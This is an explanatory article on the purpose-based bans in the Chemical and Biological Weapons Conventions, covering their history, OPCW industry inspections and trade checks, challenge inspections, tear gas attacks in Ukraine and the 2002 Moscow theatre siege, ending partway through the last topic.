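# Purpose-Based Prohibitions in the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions

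## What a ban by purpose is

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), nearly every country has given up disease and poison as weapons. Both treaties ban chemical or biological agents unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and keeps them in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban does not depend on a list of forbidden substances, so a gas that is a lawful raw material in one plant can be a weapon in another. Diplomats and lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion, though neither treaty uses the phrase.

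Phosgene is such a gas. An older review by the US National Academies describes it as the most heavily used chemical weapon of the First World War, and reports that the polyurethane industry accounts for over 85 per cent of world output. Polyurethane is used for sofa foam and wall insulation. *Phosgene*, a page by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, also lists floor coatings, footwear, medical devices and a wide range of medicines. British government guidance of the same title, updated in November 2024, puts production in the European Union at more than 10,000 tonnes a year. A treaty that banned phosgene itself would end these civilian uses too.

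A ceiling on quantity would work little better. Phosgene is too dangerous to ship in bulk, as the trade magazine Chemical Weekly (2024) explains, so plants make it on demand and use it on site at the same rate. Very little exists at any one moment, so a factory with a huge yearly output could comply with almost any ceiling on stocks. A ceiling on yearly output would have to be higher than what the foam makers need, and a government could easily set some phosgene aside within that limit.

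### The two texts

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each state party (a country bound by the treaty) undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two kinds of thing. The first is biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as prophylactic (disease-preventing) or protective ones. The second is any weapon, device or delivery system designed to spread such agents in war or for another hostile purpose.

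Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), also defines weapons by purpose, but at greater length. It counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The definition also includes munitions specifically designed to release such chemicals and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions. It covers all these things "together or separately", so a tank of toxic chemical or an empty shell can be a chemical weapon on its own.

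The substance in that tank is almost certainly a toxic chemical under the treaty, which defines the term as any chemical, whatever its origin, that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes. Phosgene and chlorine both qualify. The treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what states must declare and open to inspection, but not what counts as a weapon.

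Both conventions define a weapon mainly by the holder's purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose. The biological treaty's phrase "no justification" reads more like a demand that the holder explain the stock, but the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on these weapons, treated the two tests as versions of one criterion. In *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (2001), published in the OPCW's magazine, OPCW Synthesis, the group also insisted that the relevant intent is hostile intent, which is wider than lethal intent. It was worried about proposals to make biological weapons an international crime only where the user meant to kill, because that narrower test would have exempted "non-lethal" weapons that both conventions prohibit.

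The Chemical Weapons Convention then names four groups of purposes that it does not prohibit:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as the testing of gas masks;
- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, a toxic rocket fuel for instance;
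- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The biological treaty has a shorter list of permitted purposes, with no separate entry for military or police uses. In *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2021), a note on the treaty for the United Nations, the international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov reads "prophylactic" and "protective" as covering vaccines, treatments, protective gear and filtration. The treaty does not define "peaceful".

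Even when the purpose is permitted, the type and amount of the agent must match it. The League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932), written by experts advising the disarmament conference, noted that testing a gas mask takes an insignificant quantity of poison, and that even field trials take very little compared with an attack. A state with a warehouse full of mustard gas therefore cannot credibly say that it is testing masks. This is the only part of the test that an inspector can measure, although the clause contains no number and states still dispute how much a biological defence laboratory may make.

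### Where the rule came from

Drafters turned to purpose mostly because other approaches had failed. In May 1925, at a League of Nations conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the American senator Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting poison gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". The disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders recounts what happened next in *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), on his website, The Trench. The conference's technical committee consulted chemists and physiologists, who replied that peacetime industry used all the materials of chemical warfare every day. An export ban also posed a political problem, because it would have left countries without a chemical industry at the mercy of those that had one. So the delegates dropped the trade question and instead banned use in war, in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

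The Protocol did not ban possession. Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it bound its members only "as between themselves", and that many governments reserved the right to respond to a gas attack with gas. A state could therefore lawfully stockpile weapons for retaliation. The later conventions rule this out with the words "never under any circumstances" ("in any circumstances" in the biological treaty), which apply even if an enemy cheats or never joined. But the Protocol did supply a ban on use, which Zanders (2015), in his conference slides *A Century of Chemical Weapons*, calls the precondition for the purpose criterion to work. This seems right, since a rule that sorts chemicals by purpose needs a forbidden purpose.

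By 1932 the disarmament conference wanted to stop states from preparing for chemical war as well as waging it. The League of Nations committee, with experts from ten states, reviewed the options.

They considered banning substances that had no use except in war. They thought any such list would soon need amending, because ordinary research would turn up new poisons or someone would find a peaceful use for an old one. A country with a strong chemical industry could also make the listed substances quickly from common materials. They ruled out banning everything with both peaceful and military uses. Banning only the army's stocks, they thought, would achieve nothing, because an army bent on aggression could requisition what the factories held.

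The experts also saw problems with limiting quantities. National quotas on output would be difficult because chemical industries had grown up near their raw materials, and other states wanted to keep the industries they had built for independence. The experts said that a cap on stocks would have to allow for changing fashions in dyes, sudden outbreaks of crop pests and misjudgement by manufacturers. Such a cap would have to be so loose that it would probably prevent nothing.

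The remaining option was to leave manufacture and stocks free and prohibit only the intention to use them for chemical warfare. The experts objected to this too, because such an intention is hard to deduce from the facts. A government that subsidises its chemical industry may want fertiliser, and an abnormal stock is at most one indication among others. They found only one clear case. If a government orders for itself a substance believed to have no use except chemical warfare, it could fairly be asked to justify the order. They concluded that, apart from its moral value, a ban on preparation was "not of much practical effect".

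Diplomats adopted purpose as a criterion anyway. Zanders traces its foundations to a report of May 1932, some months before the pessimistic one, which proposed defining the weapon to include all toxic chemicals, present and future, and then exempting a limited number of legitimate purposes. A British draft convention of March 1933 adopted this approach only in part. It banned the manufacture and possession of substances "exclusively suited" to chemical warfare, apart from small amounts for research and protection, but banned dual-use substances (those with both legitimate and weapons uses) only where the holder had "intent to use them in violation of the prohibition". The conference produced no treaty. In 1954, the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty*, which brought West Germany and Italy into a western European defence pact, used a version based on quantity alone. Its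 definition of a chemical weapon excluded amounts that "do not exceed peaceful civilian requirements". The two conventions combine purpose and quantity, and apply the same test to mustard gas as to phosgene.

A ban by purpose has two large advantages over a list of banned chemicals. It covers a new poison from the day someone makes it for use as a weapon, without an amendment. *Chemical Warfare Agents*, a reference entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), gives this as the reason the Chemical Weapons Convention stays comprehensive as science advances. The ban also lets civilian industry keep using chemicals for peaceful purposes, which in practice is what allows countries with large chemical industries to sign.

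A ban by purpose is hard to verify because nobody can see an intention. The experts identified this problem in 1932, and nothing in the wording of either treaty removes it. They were somewhat too pessimistic, though, because they pictured inspectors trying to infer a government's aims from trade statistics and the size of its stocks. If a state must first declare what it makes and why, inspectors can check that declaration against what they find at the plant, which is easier. The experts had also considered factory inspection, but thought it would have to cover nearly the whole chemical industry, would expose trade secrets, and would still only delay a determined state. How far they were right about that depends on the arrangements for verification.

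### Counting objects instead

The older way to limit arms is to cap their quantity. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the great powers agreed to limit warships by tonnage, and a subcommittee considered whether similar limits could work for gas. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* quotes its answer, which was that no one could restrict the manufacture of any particular war gas because so many had growing peacetime uses. Some delegates thought a law might at least cap the quantities of certain gases, but most considered even that impracticable. The conference settled for a ban on use, in a treaty that never entered into force because France would not ratify it.

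Treaties can limit warships and missiles by number because they are large, distinct and built for war. A rival can check compliance by comparing the count with the limit, and can often make that count from outside the country. Tuzmukhamedov notes that the American and Soviet treaties on strategic nuclear weapons, from the same period as the Biological Weapons Convention, relied on "national technical means", such as satellites and long-range radar, which needed no access to the other side's territory. A satellite can photograph a phosgene plant as easily as a missile silo, but the photograph won't show whether the phosgene is for weapons or for making mattresses.

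Limits on numbers have their own weaknesses, since they normally permit the weapon up to the agreed limit and miss whatever the drafters did not think to count. Zanders has suggested ending the haggling over how many centrifuges a state may run by banning all uranium enrichment except for permitted purposes, with the same rule for every country. That is attractive as law, but the number of centrifuges also determines how quickly a state could produce material for a bomb if it decided to cheat, and a pure purpose rule leaves that unregulated. The same trade-off arises for AI chips, where an agreement could cap how many a state holds or restrict what it uses them for.

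### The machinery behind each treaty

The two bans are similar on paper but differ in how compliance is checked. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Alexander Kelle described it as the first multilateral agreement to ban a class of weapons of mass destruction, provide for verification of their elimination and create a body to oversee both. His account appears in *The CWC Review Conference* (2002), a collection from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. States submit declarations to the oversight body, the OPCW, formally reporting their relevant chemicals, facilities and activities. Its inspectors check these declarations by visiting weapons sites and civilian plants. By Kelle's count, four states had declared stockpiles at 33 locations within about five years, and two of them, India and South Korea, had never before officially acknowledged having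 any. The convention now has 193 states parties.

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 states parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office. Four more states have signed but not ratified it. The Wikipedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, as it stood in March 2026, identifies these as Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria, and lists Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel as having neither signed nor joined. The treaty has been in force since 1975 and is short. Tuzmukhamedov estimates that its fifteen articles together are barely half as long as the single article of the Chemical Weapons Convention that sets up the OPCW. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors or verification system.

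A state that suspects another of violating the Biological Weapons Convention has two routes. Under Article V, the parties agree to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems, either directly or through "appropriate international procedures within the framework of the United Nations", which the article does not specify. Article VI lets any party complain to the UN Security Council and submit all the evidence it can find. The Council may then open an investigation, with which every party has promised to cooperate. But the complainant has no right to enter the other state's laboratories to gather evidence, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

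## How the Chemical Weapons Convention checks civilian industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention has states declare their intentions in writing so that they can be checked. OPCW inspectors can check, for example, whether 300 tonnes of a solvent went to the customers listed in the company's books. An honest company can show this fairly easily, but one that diverts some of the solvent has to falsify many records.

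The detailed rules are in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, or Verification Annex (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Each state runs a national authority, an office that collects reports from companies, passes them to The Hague and escorts the inspectors. The British office deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

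### Four classes of chemical plant

The annex sorts plants by how useful their chemicals would be in a weapon and how much civilian industry needs those chemicals. Schedule 1 lists the nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no civilian use. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. A fourth class, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted carbon compounds. These plants matter because their equipment could also make scheduled chemicals.

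The thresholds and inspection terms below come from the annex and from *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority's guide for British firms.

| Class | States must declare | Routine inspection applies to | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production facilities, with no lower limit for protective work | Every declared facility | 24 hours | No limit |
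| Schedule 2 | Plants handling over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Plants making over 30 tonnes a year of one chemical | Over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other facilities | Sites making over 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

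For Schedule 2 chemicals, the amount that makes a plant subject to routine inspection (a regular visit to check its declaration) is ten times the amount that a state must declare. The OPCW therefore knows about some plants that it does not routinely inspect. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 457 declarable Schedule 2 facilities, only 229 of which were open to inspection. Nearly every declared site in the other two large classes is open to inspection.

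The classes also differ in who has to report. Plants that make, process or consume a Schedule 2 chemical must all report, so the OPCW has information from both the seller and the buyer. For Schedule 3, states declare production, imports and exports, but a firm that buys the chemical from a domestic supplier and uses it does not have to report. Chlorine is on no schedule and contains no carbon, so its makers do not have to declare it, although chlorine weapons are banned just as sarin weapons are.

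A state also may not acquire or possess more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, even for peaceful purposes. Britain enforces this limit through licences. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that in 2025 eleven organisations received licences to hold such chemicals for pharmaceutical, medical or research work, and two of the eleven could also produce them.

The one-tonne limit is a stock cap inside a treaty that otherwise works by purpose. The 1932 objection that a workable cap would be too loose to matter has little force for nerve agents, because there is almost no civilian demand for them. One tonne is also very small compared with the 70,494 tonnes of declared agent that the OPCW had verified as destroyed by July 2023. The cap gives inspectors a definite number to check, but the purpose test still applies, so a state that holds even ten kilograms of sarin for an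 attack is in breach.

### One plant, from declaration to report

Thiodiglycol is both a solvent for inks and a precursor of mustard gas. It belongs to the part of Schedule 2 with the highest thresholds, which are one tonne for declaration and ten for inspection. Suppose a company makes 300 tonnes a year and sells most of it to ink manufacturers.

The company reports twice a year through its national authority. By the start of November, the state must tell the OPCW how much thiodiglycol the plant expects to make in the coming calendar year, and when. By the end of March, it must report what the plant made, processed, consumed, imported and exported the previous year. If the company plans an extra production run, the state must declare it at least five days before the run starts.

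Under the Verification Annex, the declaration gives the owner, the address, the building, the plant's capacity, and whether the equipment is dedicated to this chemical or can make several. It must also state the purposes of production. The company reports whether it uses the thiodiglycol on site and for which type of product, sells it within the country to another manufacturer or a trader, exports it and to which states, or does something else with it. The declaration thus applies the general-purpose criterion through specific questions, and each answer should have a matching invoice or delivery note.

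A newly declared plant above the inspection threshold should receive its first visit within a year. During that visit, inspectors assess the site's risk based on the toxicity of its chemicals, the amounts stored, the plant's capacity and how easily it could be converted to making or filling toxic chemicals. The OPCW uses this assessment to decide how often to return. It must choose unpredictable dates and may not make more than two routine visits a year.

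The national authority gets at least 48 hours' warning of an inspection, and in Britain it telephones the company at once. A team of two to four inspectors then flies in, or up to six if they intend to take samples. At the airport, British officials read the team's mandate, signed by the OPCW's Director-General, and check the team's equipment against an approved list. Two days is long enough to move some drums, but probably too short to rebuild a production line or rewrite several years of accounts consistently.

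When the inspectors arrive at the plant, the company first gives them a briefing of up to three hours. They need this because, according to the UK National Authority, they arrive with little or no knowledge of the manufacturing process, which companies do not have to declare. They then walk the site, where they may look at the area where raw materials arrive, the pipes that feed the reaction vessels, the outside of the vessels, the storage tanks, the waste treatment and how the company handles batches that fail its quality tests. They may not operate anything, but they can ask to watch staff take inventory.

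The British guide also lists the details inspectors most often ask companies about, including corrosion-resistant reactors, air filters, vapour detectors, high-security fencing, the medicines in the first-aid room and the name of the nearest hospital. The guide does not explain the list, but inspectors presumably ask because people who make a warfare agent need much more protection than people who make ink solvent. This plant would have no obvious reason to stock medicines for nerve agent poisoning.

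The inspectors then turn to the accounts and draw up a material balance, a comparison of what the plant acquired with what it used, sold, destroyed or has left:

opening stock + production + purchases − sales − use on site − waste and losses = expected closing stock

If our plant began the year with 20 tonnes, made 300, sold 285 and lost 3 as waste, it should have 32 tonnes in its tanks. If the tanks hold 24, the company has to account for the missing eight. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors make this calculation for the three previous calendar years and for the current year up to the day of the visit, using production logs, stock counts, sales invoices, delivery notes and customs papers. The accuracy of the company's meters and scales limits what the method can detect. A one per cent error on 300 tonnes is three tonnes, so a smaller diversion could pass as measurement error.

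Chemical sampling can detect undeclared scheduled chemicals that a check of the accounts would miss. Plant staff take the samples while the inspectors watch, and the team normally analyses them on site. Under the Verification Annex, sampling "shall be undertaken" at Schedule 2 sites, but it is rare in practice. Inspectors took samples on 11 industry inspections in 2015, on none in 2021 or 2022, and on six in 2024, when they visited 42 Schedule 2 sites. Even if all six were at Schedule 2 sites, the other 36 visits relied on documents and on what the inspectors could see.

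Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team writes its preliminary findings and reviews them with the company and the escorts. A final report usually follows in about two weeks and can include three kinds of remark. The mildest is a recommendation that the company correct details such as an address or a product code in its next declaration. An "issue requiring further attention" is an error or omission, such as a plant that the company should have declared. The most serious remark is an "uncertainty," which inspectors record when they cannot calculate a material balance because records are missing, or cannot rule out Schedule 1 chemicals because they lacked access. It gives every other state party reason to think that the inspected state may be in breach.

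The 200 industry inspections in 2024 produced no uncertainties. The OPCW counted 11 that led to issues requiring further attention and 108 that ended with a recommendation to supply further information in declarations. Errors in declarations led inspectors to visit three sites that were not subject to inspection.

If an inspection finds no problems, the team can conclude that the plant's figures for about three years are consistent, that it saw no sign of Schedule 1 chemicals and that the equipment suits the declared business. It can't conclude that every buyer used the chemical to make ink. A buyer that uses more than a tonne a year must declare its own consumption, and inspectors may check its records. Smaller buyers don't have to declare theirs, and firms that handle only mixtures with a low concentration of the chemical generally don't either.

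The team also cannot say anything about a second plant that the state never declared. Arms-control specialists distinguish the correctness of a declaration (whether what the state declared is true) from its completeness (whether it declared everything it should have). Routine inspection tests correctness reasonably well but completeness poorly, as Syria's false declarations later showed.

The clean record of 2024 is still meaningful. Inspections remove the most convenient way to cheat, which is to divert chemicals from a working plant that has trained staff and an innocent reason to buy raw materials. A government that wants mustard gas has to build a separate supply chain instead and keep it hidden.

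### How often inspectors come

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Dividing the number of inspectable sites at the end of 2024 by 200 gives the average interval between visits in years.

| Class | Inspectable sites | Inspections in 2025 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
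| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 4.7 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other facilities | 4,441 | 130 | 34 years |
| All | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

Inspection intervals in Britain are roughly similar. The UK National Authority says Schedule 1 sites are usually inspected every two to three years and Schedule 2 sites every three to four, but declines to estimate an interval for other sites. In 2025, 66 British organisations declared production of unlisted organic chemicals, and three such sites were inspected. At that rate, there would be one inspection per organisation every 22 years.

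The differences between classes matter greatly for deterrence. If plants were selected at random, a Schedule 2 plant that did prohibited work on the side for ten years would have about a 91 per cent chance of being visited at least once. A plant in the fourth class would have about a 26 per cent chance. In practice the OPCW also takes account of risk and of when it last visited, but the gap between the two classes is too large for that to close.

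The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019 and about 80 in each of the first two pandemic years. The number had recovered to 200 by 2024. In a November 2025 budget decision, the states parties approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, and allocated about €33 million of the €83 million budget for 2026 to verification (OPCW, 2025). Even at 241 inspections a year, the average interval between inspections of a site would only fall to 21 years.

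India wanted 241 inspections as early as 2026, and argued in its statement *Administrative and Financial Matters* that the OPCW could afford them without any real increase in the budget. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed the planned return to 241. But money is only one of the constraints. In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General warned that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might make even that year's plan of 210 inspections unachievable.

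### Which plants to visit

The split of inspections between the classes can be criticised from two opposite directions. One objection is that the schedules rank chemicals by danger, so it makes little sense to devote 65 per cent of inspections to plants that are covered only because they make unlisted chemicals. Many of these plants make ordinary bulk products on equipment that would have little other use.

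The opposite objection is that the fourth class gets too little attention. It includes flexible plants that make small batches of many products, and some of these could switch to a toxic chemical more easily than a large factory built around one scheduled compound. On this view, a visit every 34 years is far too infrequent, and 130 inspections seems generous only because the class is so large.

The OPCW has refined how it selects sites. It uses software that selects them based on the risk each site's declaration suggests and the time since the last visit. When a site has plants of several classes, an inspection for one class now counts for the others, which should make repeat visits less common. In 2024 the OPCW also consulted member states on how well its selection of other facilities was working and on how it assesses risk at Schedule 2 sites. The following year there were seven more inspections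 at Schedule 2 sites and seven fewer at other facilities.

Better software is of limited use because the declarations for the fourth class contain little information. A site reports product codes, an approximate number of plants and a range for its total output. It does not describe its equipment, which determines whether it could make a weapon. The second objection therefore seems stronger in terms of risk, but acting on it would require companies to declare more as well as inspectors to travel more.

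### Matching exports with imports

The OPCW can check international trade without inspections by comparing states' declarations. When a scheduled chemical crosses a border, both the exporting and the importing state must declare it, so the OPCW can spot a shipment that only one of them reports. A state that wanted to import a precursor secretly would need the exporting state to leave the shipment undeclared too.

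The check works well for the most dangerous chemicals. States declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023, and the sending and receiving states agreed on 28 of them. It works much less well for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. The OPCW found 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, and in 567 of them, or 70 per cent, the two states' figures did not match. These discrepancies involved 89 states.

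Most of these mismatches probably have ordinary causes, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, or two customs services that classify a mixture differently. But a check that flags seven cases in ten is of limited use for finding a real diversion. With nearly 570,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in trade that year, a few diverted tonnes would be easy to overlook. Confidentiality rules also complicate the follow-up. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) had to add guidance on how states should correspond about mismatches without breaching those rules.

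Late declarations make the comparison harder still, because the OPCW has nothing to compare until both sides have reported. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 76 states met the 31 March 2025 deadline for their 2024 declarations, and that another 25 submitted theirs over the following year. Kuwait's arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late.

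The convention also restricts trade with countries outside it. Since April 2000, three years after it entered into force, it has allowed states parties to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another. This keeps precursors away from states that accept no inspections, and it gave chemical exporters a commercial reason to want their own governments to join.

### Trade secrets and the industry's support

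The convention addresses long-standing concerns about trade secrets through managed access, a set of techniques that let a company hide what is irrelevant while still showing that it complies. The company may remove papers from an office, cover equipment, log off its computers or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. It can also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet out of many and the company opens only that one.

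The UK National Authority advises firms to use concealment sparingly during inspections, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions. A company that covers a reactor must still find another way to show that it is not using the reactor to make a weapon.

Further protections apply to what the inspectors learn. They may ask only for information they need for the inspection. Before inspectors leave a British site, officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent. The company has a say in how the OPCW classifies the report, and unauthorised disclosure in Britain is a crime. In India, escorts are responsible for protecting a plant's confidential information, according to *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a guide from the national authority, the NACWC. Other governments can obtain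 a list of declared Schedule 2 sites and the chemicals each one handles, but the list omits tonnages, capacities and purposes.

Chemical companies helped shape these rules. Their trade associations advised governments during the negotiations in Geneva, and firms opened plants for trial inspections before the treaty existed. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries publicly backed a ban. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, forerunner of the American Chemistry Council, later lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty.

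Chemical companies probably supported the convention for several reasons. Iraq had bought precursors abroad for the gas it used against Iran in the 1980s, and no company wanted to be linked to another such case. Inspections looked likely to come anyway, so companies were better off helping to write the rules. The convention also banned Schedule 2 trade with non-members, so exporters in a country that stayed out would lose customers to competitors elsewhere. The burden was bearable too, since a typical plant can expect one visit of about a day in several decades. Biotechnology and drug companies later reached a different conclusion when governments proposed inspections for biological weapons.

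### Challenge inspections

The checks described so far cover sites that a state has chosen to declare. The convention deals with hidden plants through the challenge inspection, which another state party can request at any site, declared or not. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice. A larger team than usual may then work around the clock for up to 84 hours, although the state may still use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

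The accused state has no right to refuse the inspection. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser therefore does not need to win a majority, as states seeking action from an international body usually do, and no state has a veto.

Yet no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The likely reasons are political. A government that requests one has to name a site and give its grounds, which may reveal an intelligence source. If the team finds nothing, because the accusation was wrong or because evidence was removed during those 12 hours, the accused state can present the result as proof of its innocence. It may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of a site the accuser would prefer to keep private.

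Governments also have gentler options. They can ask for clarification, bilaterally or through the Executive Council, and a state that believes it has suffered an attack can invite OPCW experts onto its territory, as Ukraine has done. Governments have used the clarification process to address allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war. In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General reported that the governments concerned were in dialogue, monitored by the Council, and that nobody had submitted a sufficiently substantiated request for further action. The Director-General added that OPCW staff have no authority to act on their own initiative.

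Challenge inspections have probably become harder to request because no state has ever requested one. The first request would now be close to a public accusation of breaking the treaty, whereas occasional requests from the start might have made them seem routine. A state with a secret plant must still allow for the possibility of an inspection, which may deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. The OPCW trains its inspectors for such a mission, and Britain and several other countries have staged practice runs with it, but always with a willing host.

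## Tear gas, anaesthetics and unlisted poisons

Factory inspections deal with chemicals by the tonne, but the Chemical Weapons Convention also applies to a single tear gas grenade or a few milligrams of frog toxin. Thresholds and schedules are little help in these cases, so whether a state has broken the treaty depends almost entirely on why it used the chemical.

### Tear gas in the street and in the trench

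Police forces around the world use tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows because domestic riot control is a permitted purpose. The convention classes tear gas as a riot control agent, meaning an unlisted chemical that quickly irritates the senses or disables people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. But under Article I the states parties promise not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare", so a soldier cannot lawfully throw a police tear gas grenade into an enemy trench.

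There are two arguments for this ban, although it can look perverse because the soldier may lawfully throw an explosive grenade into the same trench. First, tear gas can make other weapons more deadly in battle. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russian forces drop tear gas from drones to force Ukrainian soldiers from their shelters into the open, where they are easier to shoot. Second, tear gas can lead to escalation, because troops who see a cloud drifting towards them cannot tell at once whether it is tear gas or nerve agent, and may respond as if it were nerve agent.

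The treaty does not define "method of warfare", so some uses of tear gas are open to argument. Under a 1975 presidential order, the United States reserves the right to use it in wartime for purposes such as controlling rioting prisoners of war and rescuing downed aircrews. Using it to attack an occupied trench, however, is clearly a method of warfare.

At Ukraine's request, OPCW experts have made three technical assistance visits to the country to collect evidence of such attacks for laboratory testing. After the first visit, the OPCW (2024) reported that a grenade from a trench, and soil from a dark splatter next to it, contained CS, a common tear gas. In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) reported CS or related compounds in all the grenades that Ukraine had collected from dugouts at two more positions.

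The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the third case. On 28 February 2025, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Mariivka, on the Dnieper, intercepted the video feed of a small drone flying towards their dugout. Their commander shot at it from about 30 metres, and it hit the ground and caught fire. The guards who put out the fire saw two grenades beside the wreck. Investigators from Ukraine's security service arrived the next day and filmed themselves taking samples.

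The OPCW team did not collect these samples itself, so it had to establish that they came from Mariivka. It interviewed six people, compared their accounts with the time stamps on photographs, videos and phone messages, and checked the seals on the samples. Two laboratories, working separately, found CS in one grenade and on the plants next to it. The other grenade had burned and contained mainly the breakdown products of CS. One laboratory found a trace of CS on the drone's frame. Neither laboratory found CS on the control plants, which the investigators had taken from about 15 metres away, but one found a trace in the control soil.

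This is good evidence that a drone carried tear gas to a military position. The position was a front-line dugout, where there was no riot to control, so the purpose is fairly clear. For tear gas in wartime, a chemical test and a reliable record of where the sample came from therefore provide most of the evidence needed to show a breach.

They do not show who was responsible. The report refers only to "opposing troops" and makes no attribution (a finding on who carried out an attack). In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General explained that the states parties had told the staff to set up arrangements for identifying perpetrators only in Syria, and that the states parties would have to decide case by case anywhere else.

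Ukraine has therefore done the attribution itself, with OPCW help, according to an Associated Press account relayed by Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026) reports that the national report runs to 79 pages and that 35 countries and the European Union welcomed it. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) puts the number at 34 countries and the EU. Russia's envoy replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

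Ukraine also says it has documented more than 14,000 such attacks, according to *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН. The OPCW's laboratories have tested samples from only a handful of them. Those tests make the larger claim more believable, but they can't confirm the number.

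Russia disputes the OPCW's role as well as Ukraine's evidence. Russia's mission in The Hague, quoted by the state news agency TASS, argued that technical assistance covers only an assessment of chemical incidents and gives the OPCW no right to interview witnesses or collect videos. Yet in July 2025 Russia asked the OPCW for a visit under the same provision, and in March 2026 the two were still discussing the legal and technical terms.

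Russia has also accused Ukraine of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. In July 2026 its envoy said that Russia had given the OPCW evidence of smoke grenades containing chloropicrin at Ukrainian positions in the Donetsk region, according to *Россия представила ОЗХО новую информацию о нарушении Украиной Конвенции о химоружии* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета. Chloropicrin is a soil fumigant that armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. It is on Schedule 3, so it cannot count as a riot control agent.

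### An anaesthetic in a Moscow theatre

The word "including" in the exemption for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" suggests that police may use toxic chemicals for purposes other than riot control, but the treaty does not list any. Lawyers often give execution by lethal injection as an example.

In October 2002, around 40 armed Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre and held more than 800 people hostage. On 26 October, Russian special forces filled the auditorium with an anaesthetic aerosol, stormed the building and killed the militants. The US State Department, in a statement quoted by the news site LatestLY, puts the number of dead hostages at 129. Most died from the aerosol, and poor medical care increased the death toll.

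Russia's health minister said within days that the aerosol was based on derivatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, but the government did not publish its composition. Chemists at Porton Down, Britain's defence laboratory, later tested clothing from two British survivors and urine from a third survivor. In 2012 they reported that the aerosol was a mixture of carfentanil, which vets use to sedate large animals, and remifentanil, which anaesthetists use in surgery, but they could not determine the proportions.

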